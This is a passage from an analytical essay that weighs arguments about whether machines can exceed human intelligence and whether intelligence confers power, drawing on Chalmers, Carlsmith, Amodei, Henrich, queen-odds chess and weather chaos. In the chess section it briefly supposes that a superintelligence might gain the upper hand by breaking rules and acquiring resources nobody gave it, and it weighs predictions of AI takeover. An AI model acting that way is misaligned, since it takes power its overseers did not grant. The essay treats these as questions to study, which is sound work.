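Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument and concluded that human thinking relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if Penrose is right, these processes would still be physical, so engineers could try to build a device that used them. The device wouldn't be an ordinary computer, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require AI to be one.

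The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can't create systems of a higher computational class, and so can't create superintelligence. Chalmers replied that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. If human brains compute only what ordinary computers can, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and there is no sign that Einstein was near the limit of intelligence within that class.

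Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that people don't think by following explicit rules about symbols, which is how the AI programs of the time worked. His criticism of those programs has held up well. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a different kind of machine, such as a network of simple connected units. Engineers can build such networks too, and today's leading AI models are neural networks.

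John Searle's objection concerns premise 3. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for choosing which Chinese characters to pass out in answer to those passed in. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands nothing. Searle concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but he avoids the dispute in this argument by defining intelligence wholly in terms of behavior. His conclusion therefore covers what a superintelligent machine could do, but not whether it would understand or feel anything. A machine that designs better drugs or weapons than any human would have the same effects whether or not it had a mind.

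Other critics objected that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that engineers could supply both, or simulate them along with the brain, though simulation would take more computing power. The only objection he didn't reject was a strong form of dualism, in which something nonphysical moves matter in the brain. He saw little evidence for it but didn't rule it out.

### Whether human behavior can be learned from data

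Current models were built with machine learning, not brain emulation, and one recent objection applies specifically to machine learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, but claim to have proved that learning it from examples is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.

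They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets a very low standard:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, and n is the length of its description in bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s.
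- |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance that a random behavior looks human.
- ε(n) is a small margin. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

So the program only has to do slightly better than chance, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find it some of the time.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve one already known to be intractable. In that other problem, someone receives a stream of yes-or-no data, knows that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and has to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, that person could run it on the data and decide by checking whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh examples. Since no fast method can solve the other problem, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that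 Dr. Ingenia has no fast method either. In their view, any AI that people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", and anyone who finds it humanlike hasn't tested it hard enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the reduction. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on records of human behavior, but the proof applies it to arbitrary data. Human behavior is highly structured; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit such structure but fail on data without it. The proof still works if we replace "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter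 than average gray.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. He claims only that nobody has shown that human-like AI can't be learned. But even a repaired proof would limit how closely machines can imitate people, and a machine can outperform people without resembling them, as chess programs do.

### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers also argued from the fact that nature has already solved the problem once.

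1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, if there are no defeaters.

Engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because they can plan ahead and understand what they are making, which evolution cannot do.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two readings of premise 2. The first is that the problem must be fairly easy if blind evolution solved it, so clever engineers will solve it somehow. This requires a confidence in engineers that evolution provides no evidence for. The second is that we could rerun evolution on a computer, which requires enough computing power. On either reading, the argument assumes that intelligence was reasonably easy for evolution to produce, and our own existence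 is surprisingly weak evidence of that.

Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10^1000 of them, everyone who can consider the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, its evolution on Earth is weak evidence of how easily it evolves.

How much this damages the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that your room is one of the first ten.

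Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all observers. A low room number was certain under heads but had only a one-in-a-hundred chance under tails, so seeing one makes heads a hundred times more likely than tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. That made tails a hundred times more likely than heads before you saw the number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

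The Self-Indication Assumption is almost enough by itself to save the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so under this assumption someone who began with even odds should conclude that intelligence is 10^1000 times likelier to evolve easily than rarely. Many people will find that suspicious, because it would outweigh practically any biological evidence to the contrary. The assumption also implies that if there is even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does.

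The Self-Sampling Assumption gives no such boost, since all evolved observers find intelligence in their past under either hypothesis. Anyone who adopts it needs evidence that observers would not necessarily have found. Shulman and Bostrom consider animals whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago and the elephant lineage about 100 million years ago, and both animals also use tools well. This makes it less likely that memory, learning and tool use were the hard part of evolving intelligence.

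Luck could still have played a role at other steps. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and as far as we know those evolved only once. No other living species has gone from crow-level to human-level intelligence, although that may be because the first species to do so takes over the planet. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument without crippling it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, repeats their conclusion. Chalmers responded by relying mainly on emulation and less on evolution.

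The progress of AI since 2012 is better evidence than octopuses of how hard intelligence is to build, because it isn't subject to a selection effect. Evolved observers are bound to find that evolution produced them, but nothing guarantees that their machines will be able to hold a conversation or prove theorems.

### How much computation evolution used

Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that Earth's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any one time. They calculated that simulating a billion years of animal neurons in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. (Their inputs seem to give about 10^34 at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the day could perform 10^16. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could reduce the computing needed by many factors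 of ten by selecting directly for intelligence instead of for parasite resistance and everything else evolution selects for. They couldn't tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in 2020 for an influential forecast of when AI would transform the world. Her reasoning had three steps.

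1. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds.
2. The average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second. About 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time, which makes 10^25 operations a second in total.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^41 operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to the forecast in 2022, noted that Google had trained PaLM, then one of the largest language models, with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly 17 orders of magnitude less.

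Critics argued that the figure could be too low or too high. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that animals need a world to live in, so a simulation of evolution has to include one. The extra computation could be trivial if something like the video game Minecraft is enough, or overwhelming if the simulation needs a realistic planet. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated how much computation living things could have done with the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Their upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 are somewhat below Cotra's estimate, but don't include the computation needed to simulate a world.

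Cotra gave the evolutionary figure only a 10 percent weight in her forecast, and it now seems to be mainly of historical interest. Ten million chips that each performed 10^16 operations a second would need about 30 billion years to reach 10^41 operations, so developers must have trained the current models with far less. They had a large head start because they used human writing, which contains much of what evolution and culture took so long to produce. Relying on human writing might limit how far the models can exceed humans, but that is a separate question from whether they can match them.

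### Whether humans are near the peak

In a 2016 talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris argued against the possibility that machines would match the human brain but not exceed it. He called it "the crucial insight" that we don't stand on a peak of intelligence or anywhere near it. He added the word "likely", which Davey (2016) omitted when summarizing the talk in *Sam Harris TED Talk* for the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with the risks of AI. The qualification is warranted because this claim is the least certain of Harris's three assumptions.

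Harris asked his audience to picture a line of intelligence with a chicken at one end, ordinary people further along, and John von Neumann beyond them. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line continues far past von Neumann. The picture is persuasive, but by itself it only shows that there is a lot of room below us, not how much there is above.

John von Neumann was an exceptionally gifted mathematician, yet his brain had the same basic design as everyone else's, ran on the same food and was, as far as anyone knows, of ordinary size. If modest variations on one design can make that much difference in ability, the typical human brain is not at the limit even of its own design.

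Human evolution also suggests that greater intelligence than ours is possible. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, describes humans as "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". A species that gradually evolves greater intelligence will start building a civilization soon after it becomes able to, so we should expect to be near the minimum intelligence required. Evolution also worked under constraints unrelated to thinking. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and for most of history a brain that used more energy increased the risk of starvation.

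Chalmers considers two reasons why machines might not surpass human intelligence, and finds neither very plausible. The first is that the human brain might be a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse even though much better designs exist. That would explain why evolution got stuck, but it wouldn't stop engineers who don't start from a brain. The second is that greater intelligence might be possible, but humans might be unable to create it. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit on what we can build fell exactly at our own level.

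### Brains compared with hardware

Machines have room to exceed the human brain partly because of physical differences between the two. The table compares a brain with the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and with computers generally. Most of the figures are rounded textbook values.

| | Human brain | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 120 meters per second | about 200 million meters per second in optical fiber |
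| Pace of the parts | a few hundred pulses per second at most | roughly 2 billion cycles per second |
| Computation | perhaps 10^15 operations per second | about 10^15 operations per second for one H100 |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 700 watts for one H100 |
| Size | about 1.4 kilograms | up to a building full of chips |
| Copying | impossible | as easy as copying a file |

The estimate of the brain's computation is the least certain entry. It comes from Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He mainly estimated how many signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, and how many arithmetic operations it would take to model the effect of each signal. He put these at 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second and 1 to 100 operations per signal, which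 gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He checked this range against artificial systems that do the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and against the minimum energy that physics requires for a computation. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that matching it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

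If Carlsmith is right, a single chip can already perform as many operations as a brain. He warned that this does not mean the chip could think like a brain, because it would also need enough memory, fast access to that memory, and the right software, which might be very hard to create. His figure is best taken as a reason to doubt that a lack of raw computing power will keep machines below the human level.

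The brain's greatest advantage is energy efficiency. On the middle estimate, it performs as many operations as an H100 on about one thirty-fifth of the power. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, its advantage is a hundred times larger, and if it performs 10^13, the chip is somewhat more efficient. But a brain can't use more than its 20 watts, while a company can connect as many chips as it can afford to run.

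Harris stressed the advantage of speed. He said that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is correct, since a million weeks is about 19,000 years, but he was comparing the speed of parts, not of whole minds. According to AISafety.info, a machine finishes the same computation in a millionth of the time only if it performs a million times as many operations each second, a condition Harris left out.

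On Carlsmith's middle estimate, running a single researcher at a million times human speed would take a million H100s. The chips would draw about 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power plant, and would have to divide up one train of thought without delays while they wait for one another. It would be easier to use the same chips to run a million copies of the researcher at ordinary speed, so copying may matter more than speed in practice. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human scientist, and what she has learned can't be transferred to the next. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows, each with all the skills of the original from the start.

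### Extendible methods

Better hardware makes a mind faster or allows more copies of it, but making it more intelligent requires improving the method that produced it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He argues that human-level AI will come from such a method or soon lead to one. If so, AI more intelligent than any human should follow soon after.

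Chalmers notes that reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't an extendible method, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Adding detail improves a crude emulation, but a perfect emulation of an average person is only as intelligent as an average person. Emulation is therefore an odd foundation for the whole argument, since it provides the strongest case that machines can match human intelligence but, on its own, gives no reason to think they can exceed it.

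Emulation could still help in other ways. Researchers could run the emulated brains faster, put thousands of them to work on AI, or alter them in experiments that would be unethical on a living brain. Any of these might lead to an extendible method.

Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm, add data or train for longer. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that, for this step, the method only has to take machines from the human level to somewhat above it, and that how hard each further improvement would be is a separate question. Recent results support him, since the best models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 kept rising past the average human's.

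### The ceiling of human data

A more specific objection is that machine learning might stall at the human level because language models begin by learning to predict what people write. According to this objection, even a perfect predictor of human writing would write only as well as humans do.

Imitators can do better than the people they imitate, though not by an unlimited amount. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games by weak players, rated no higher than 1000. When the researchers had a model choose its most probable move almost every time, it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move, so the model's most probable move works like the result of a vote. The effect depends on that variety, because a vote cannot correct an error that everyone makes. A model trained on players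 rated up to 1500 did not surpass them in the same way.

A model can also combine what different people know. No one has read all of medicine, law and chemistry, but a language model has been trained on a good part of the writing in all three. Its knowledge is therefore broader than any one person's, though it is still limited to what somebody already knew.

To get past the limits of imitation, a system has to learn from results instead of examples, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Its predecessor, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by studying human games, but AlphaGo Zero received only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days and about five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. The researchers also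 trained a similar network on human professionals' games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day.

Go is an easy case because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. Mathematics is harder, but a proof is similarly either valid or not. Developers now train language models first on human writing and then on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2026, models trained this way solved several problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, which suggests that human data does not set a firm limit on what they can do.

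In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

By July 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had been found with Anthropic's model Fable. According to the conjecture, if a map defined by polynomials can be undone near every point, then another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. This makes it hard to attribute the result to computing speed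 alone.

The third result concerns how quickly a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers, known as matrices. For n-by-n matrices, the school method takes about n^3 steps. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. As Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that achieves 2.25, and in November a proof that no method can do better. Outside researchers have independently re-proved the faster method, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent.

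These results refute the claim that systems trained on human data can't exceed the best humans at anything intellectual, but they are consistent with the more cautious claim that such systems can exceed us only where something other than human opinion corrects them. When people train a model to write essays by rating its attempts, they reward whatever they like, and they can't reward a quality they can't recognize. Progress may therefore still level off where a computer can't check the answer, as Ord warns.

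### Tasks that humans already do perfectly

Machines cannot exceed humans at some tasks because people already do them as well as possible. Any attentive adult can play perfect tic-tac-toe, so no superintelligence could beat them at it. The same is true of reading clear print aloud or counting the chairs in a room. In checkers, where perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, the best human players came close to playing perfectly.

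Chance also limits how much intelligence can help. Nobody can correctly predict the flips of a fair coin more than half the time on average, so a machine with unlimited intelligence would do no better than a child.

On other tasks, such as passing for human or judging whether a sentence sounds natural to native English speakers, humans are the standard. Native speakers as a group can't be wrong about what sounds natural to them. A machine could predict their judgment better than any one of them could, but it couldn't improve on the group's judgment.

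Even on these tasks, a machine can be faster or cheaper. The tasks are also very simple, decided by chance, or judged by human reactions, unlike most intellectual work, such as designing a drug or finding a proof. Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which we know both the limit and how far people were from it. The number of steps grows as a power of the number of rows. The lowest possible exponent is 2.25, and after half a century of effort the best human method had reached about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that difference means about three times as many steps, ignoring constant factors.

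## How much power intelligence confers

All four versions of the argument end with machines that are more intelligent than humans. To conclude that these machines would transform the economy or escape our control, one needs the further premise that intelligence confers power. Finding the new method for multiplying matrices took great intelligence, but the method saves time only if engineers build it into software and the saving outweighs the overhead. A machine could make many such discoveries without changing the world much.

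### Intelligence, capability and power

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems. Capability is the ability to achieve outcomes with given resources. Power is control over resources and over other agents, whether people, companies or machines. A surgeon in a prison cell may know how to save a man dying down the corridor. She would be capable of saving him if she had a scalpel and access to him, but the warden has the power because he holds the keys.

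In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Patel also describes a puzzle someone put to him: if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel concludes that he had defined intelligence as power.

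Legg and Hutter's similar definition avoids this result because it scores every agent in the same environments. Stalin would face each one without his army and secret police, and would score well only if he chose better actions than other people would in the same position. The puzzle arises when we judge intelligence by what people achieve in the actual world, where they start with very different resources.

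Magnus Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that much talk of superintelligence confuses cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, our cars would go no faster and our power plants would produce no more energy. We could design better ones, but Vinding estimates that most such machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double a couple of times at most. Energy is a favorable example for him because the limit is so close, whereas nobody knows of a similar limit on how good medicines could be.

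The premise that intelligence confers power has a modest form and a strong form. The modest form is that more intelligence brings more power if everything else is equal, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong form is that enough intelligence brings power from almost any starting position. It implies, for example, that a sufficiently intelligent prisoner could almost always talk her way out of her cell. Predictions that a superintelligence would take over the world depend on something close to the strong form.

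### Humans and other apes

The usual evidence for the strong form is the position of humans among the animals. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Yudkowsky pointed out that humans are soft and slow and have no claws or armor, yet have left footprints on the Moon. To the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replied that guns are themselves a product of intelligence.

*Four Background Claims* (2015), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on the same comparison, arguing that humans came to dominate other species by being more intelligent, not stronger or more agile. *General intelligence*, an article on the website LessWrong, stresses how widely humans can apply this advantage. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

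The biological difference between humans and chimpanzees seems small. Chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA, and our brains are only about three times as large as theirs. MIRI notes that our genus, *Homo*, split off from others 2.8 million years ago, which is very recent in evolutionary terms. If so small a change gave humans control of the planet, a machine with a similar lead over us might leave us in the chimpanzees' current position, surviving only in places set aside for us.

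David Chapman points out in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't result from a rise in innate intelligence. Because the human brain stayed roughly the same while human power grew so much, the brain can't by itself explain that growth.

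The psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offer a different explanation in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). In their account, a society works like a large brain whose parts are people learning from one another, and no individual could reinvent more than a tiny part of what the society knows. Most inventions combine existing ideas, improve them slightly or come about by accident. They therefore depend less on rare geniuses than on how many people are in contact, how faithfully they copy each other and how much they differ in what they try.

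Henrich likes to cite explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo. The explorers copied them, but apparently left out the steps that remove a substance harmful to people who live on the plant. Both men died. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had developed over many generations.

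Experiments also suggest that human ability depends partly on learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to more than a hundred chimpanzees and a similar number of two-year-old children. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues (2014) had students pass on an image-editing skill through ten "generations". Skill rose over time when students could learn from five members of the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one.

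The evidence from history is harder to interpret. Henrich argues that the people of Tasmania gradually lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland, because too few people were left to maintain the skills. Other researchers doubt this, since people may give up tools they no longer need.

The collective brain still depends on individual brains. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to talk. Human culture was all around her, but she could take in only a little of it. Most likely, our ancestors crossed a threshold at which they could learn from each other well enough for knowledge to build up, and that knowledge then produced most of their power. If so, the comparison with apes shows how much it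 matters to cross that threshold, but it is much weaker evidence about what a further increase in intelligence would bring to someone already above it.

### Machines that copy and share

Defenders of the ape comparison can accept all this and reply that machines will have a better collective brain than humans do. Current models start with much of human culture, and developers can copy whatever one machine learns to all the others. MIRI adds that software spread over many computers could coordinate faster and better than humans do.

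The best-known version of this idea comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects the hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". At the low end, one million copies working at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people.

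A population of AI copies would far exceed any human society in size and in how faithfully it copies information. Its weakness would be a lack of variety, the remaining ingredient in Muthukrishna and Henrich's account. Copies of one model tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes, and the chess experiment on weak players showed that a vote can't correct an error all the voters share. Developers could reduce this problem by training groups of copies differently, as Amodei suggests.

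Patel argues that eighteenth-century Britain outcompeted other countries because it had many people like Trevithick and ways for them to work together, though Trevithick himself gained little. He therefore expects automated firms to win in the ordinary ways that firms do, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone else. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies with a shared goal could act as one agent. On this view, the copies would together have a physicist's knowledge and a politician's grasp of people, which are rarely found in one person.

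### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects as extreme both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that it would add little because data and social rules already set the pace of progress. He asks instead about what economists would call the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. For example, if an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei lists five factors that could keep the marginal return to intelligence low.

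- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better until someone built a larger accelerator.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
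- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many changes. Clinical trials are one example.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives a sense of how much such limits matter. If intelligence can speed up a fraction f of a project by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

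1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five of them for thinking and five for waiting on cells, animals and patients. If the thinking took no time, the drug would still take five years.

| Share of the project that intelligence can speed up | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
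| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

The figure in the first column matters more than the machine's speed, and nobody knows what it should be for most kinds of work. Intelligence can also change that figure. Amodei distinguishes the short run, when the other factors limit what intelligence can do, from the long run, when intelligence gets around most of them. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals.

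He is optimistic about biology for this reason. He thinks that about one major new tool or technique a year, such as gene editing, has driven more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, the field could find such tools at least ten times as fast. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

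Some critics think Amodei gives his five factors too much weight. The LessWrong commentary *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that far more intellectual labor than our civilization has ever spent on any topic couldn't speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. MIRI likewise argued that a team working at a thousand times normal speed would surely outperform an ordinary team, even in experimental science, because it could quickly invent better instruments.

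Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about what intelligence can add. In his model, a researcher picks hypotheses to test, and a fraction r of those available would lead to progress. The researcher picks the best one with probability β, which stands for intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. Each test therefore succeeds with probability

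β + (1 − β)·r

and takes the same time whoever runs it. Compare a researcher with β = 0.9 to one with β = 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the more intelligent researcher makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If a tenth are, the factor is 4.8. However rare the good hypotheses become, it never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

Luuk also simulated research in which each test took either 1 or 100 units of time. Even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units to finish with slow tests, compared with 9.4 with fast ones. With fast tests, adding steps that needed official approval cut the more intelligent researcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

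The ceiling follows from how Luuk set up the model. His researchers can choose only which test to run, and β can't go above 1. A researcher who invented a test that took a tenth of the time would exceed the limit, and Amodei thinks the most important biological discoveries were of that kind. The model shows how little intelligence helps while methods and rules stay fixed.

Chollet has suggested another kind of limit. In posts quoted on the blog Noahpinion, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, which fits his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is so round that further work makes little difference. But even if nothing could learn much more efficiently than the best humans, a machine could still be more capable than they are by having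 more experience, more memory and more copies of itself.

### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI is very good at writing it and the work doesn't have to wait for biological processes such as cell growth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), MIT Sloan's account of the study.

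Amdahl's law can reproduce the gap. If coding made up about 36 percent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would raise releases by 30 percent. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing it and getting it to users. This is a rough illustration, because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest increase found, 180 percent, and some of the extra code may have been of little use.

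The result counts against inferring economic effects directly from how much work AI can do. It is weaker evidence about more advanced AI, which could also do the testing and reviewing. Even then, downloads might lag behind releases because people have limited time to try new programs, and better engineering wouldn't change that.

### Chess without a queen

Chess allows a cleaner test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. The best programs have been too strong for any human for about two decades, so people who want an interesting game make the program start without some of its pieces. The largest common handicap is the queen. On the usual scale, the queen is worth 9 of the 39 points a player starts with, excluding the king, so the program gives up almost a quarter of its forces.

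One version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero is trained to play without its queen, a handicap that would decide a game between equal players. It regularly beats strong club players in fast games and has beaten some grandmasters. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so without a queen it rates almost every move as losing. The handicap version avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated, which gives its opponent more chances to make mistakes.

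The engine's advantage shrinks when the human has more time to think. If a second strong engine takes the side with the extra queen, the handicapped engine has practically no chance, because skill can win such games only when the opponent makes mistakes. In some positions, no amount of skill is enough to win. A player with only a king left, for example, can never give checkmate, even against a beginner.

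This supports a qualified version of the strong premise. A large enough gap in skill can overcome a serious material disadvantage, but how serious depends on how often the less skilled side errs and how much the more skilled side starts with. People make many mistakes outside chess too, and a superintelligence could presumably exploit them. But there the less skilled side can bring in more resources, change the rules or refuse to play. The more skilled side might also break the rules, for example by acquiring resources that nobody gave it.

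### Weather and hurricanes

Weather forecasting shows what intelligence can gain where the obstacle is chaos and not an opponent. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every two days, then measuring today's weather twice as accurately makes the forecast useful for two days longer. In general, improving the measurements by a factor G adds

2 · log₂(G) days

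A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings, so it adds about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds only 40. Amodei similarly argues that even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead.

The formula also overstates the benefit of better measurements, because it assumes that tiny errors grow no faster than large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who had discovered chaos in a simple model of the atmosphere, argued that errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in whole storm systems. Better measurements remove the larger errors, but the smaller ones that remain spread to larger features sooner.

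To see why this creates a finite limit, suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to those twice as large. In a standard theory of turbulence, each earlier step, from features half the size, takes about 0.63 times as long. Counting back from the last step, they take 5, 3.1, 2 and 1.2 days and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 13.5 days. A hyperbolic curve can reach infinity at a finite date for the same reason. Lorenz put the limit at roughly two weeks. Today's forecasts are useful for about ten days, so if he is right, even perfect instruments would add far less than 20 days.

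Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with modern weather models in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, finding that a tenfold reduction in the starting errors would extend forecasts by up to five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit by searching for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts from a Google DeepMind AI weather model. Forecasts from those conditions kept some skill beyond 30 days. But finding those conditions required data on the later weather, which no forecaster has. AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Selz and Craig (2023) found that one such model failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors.

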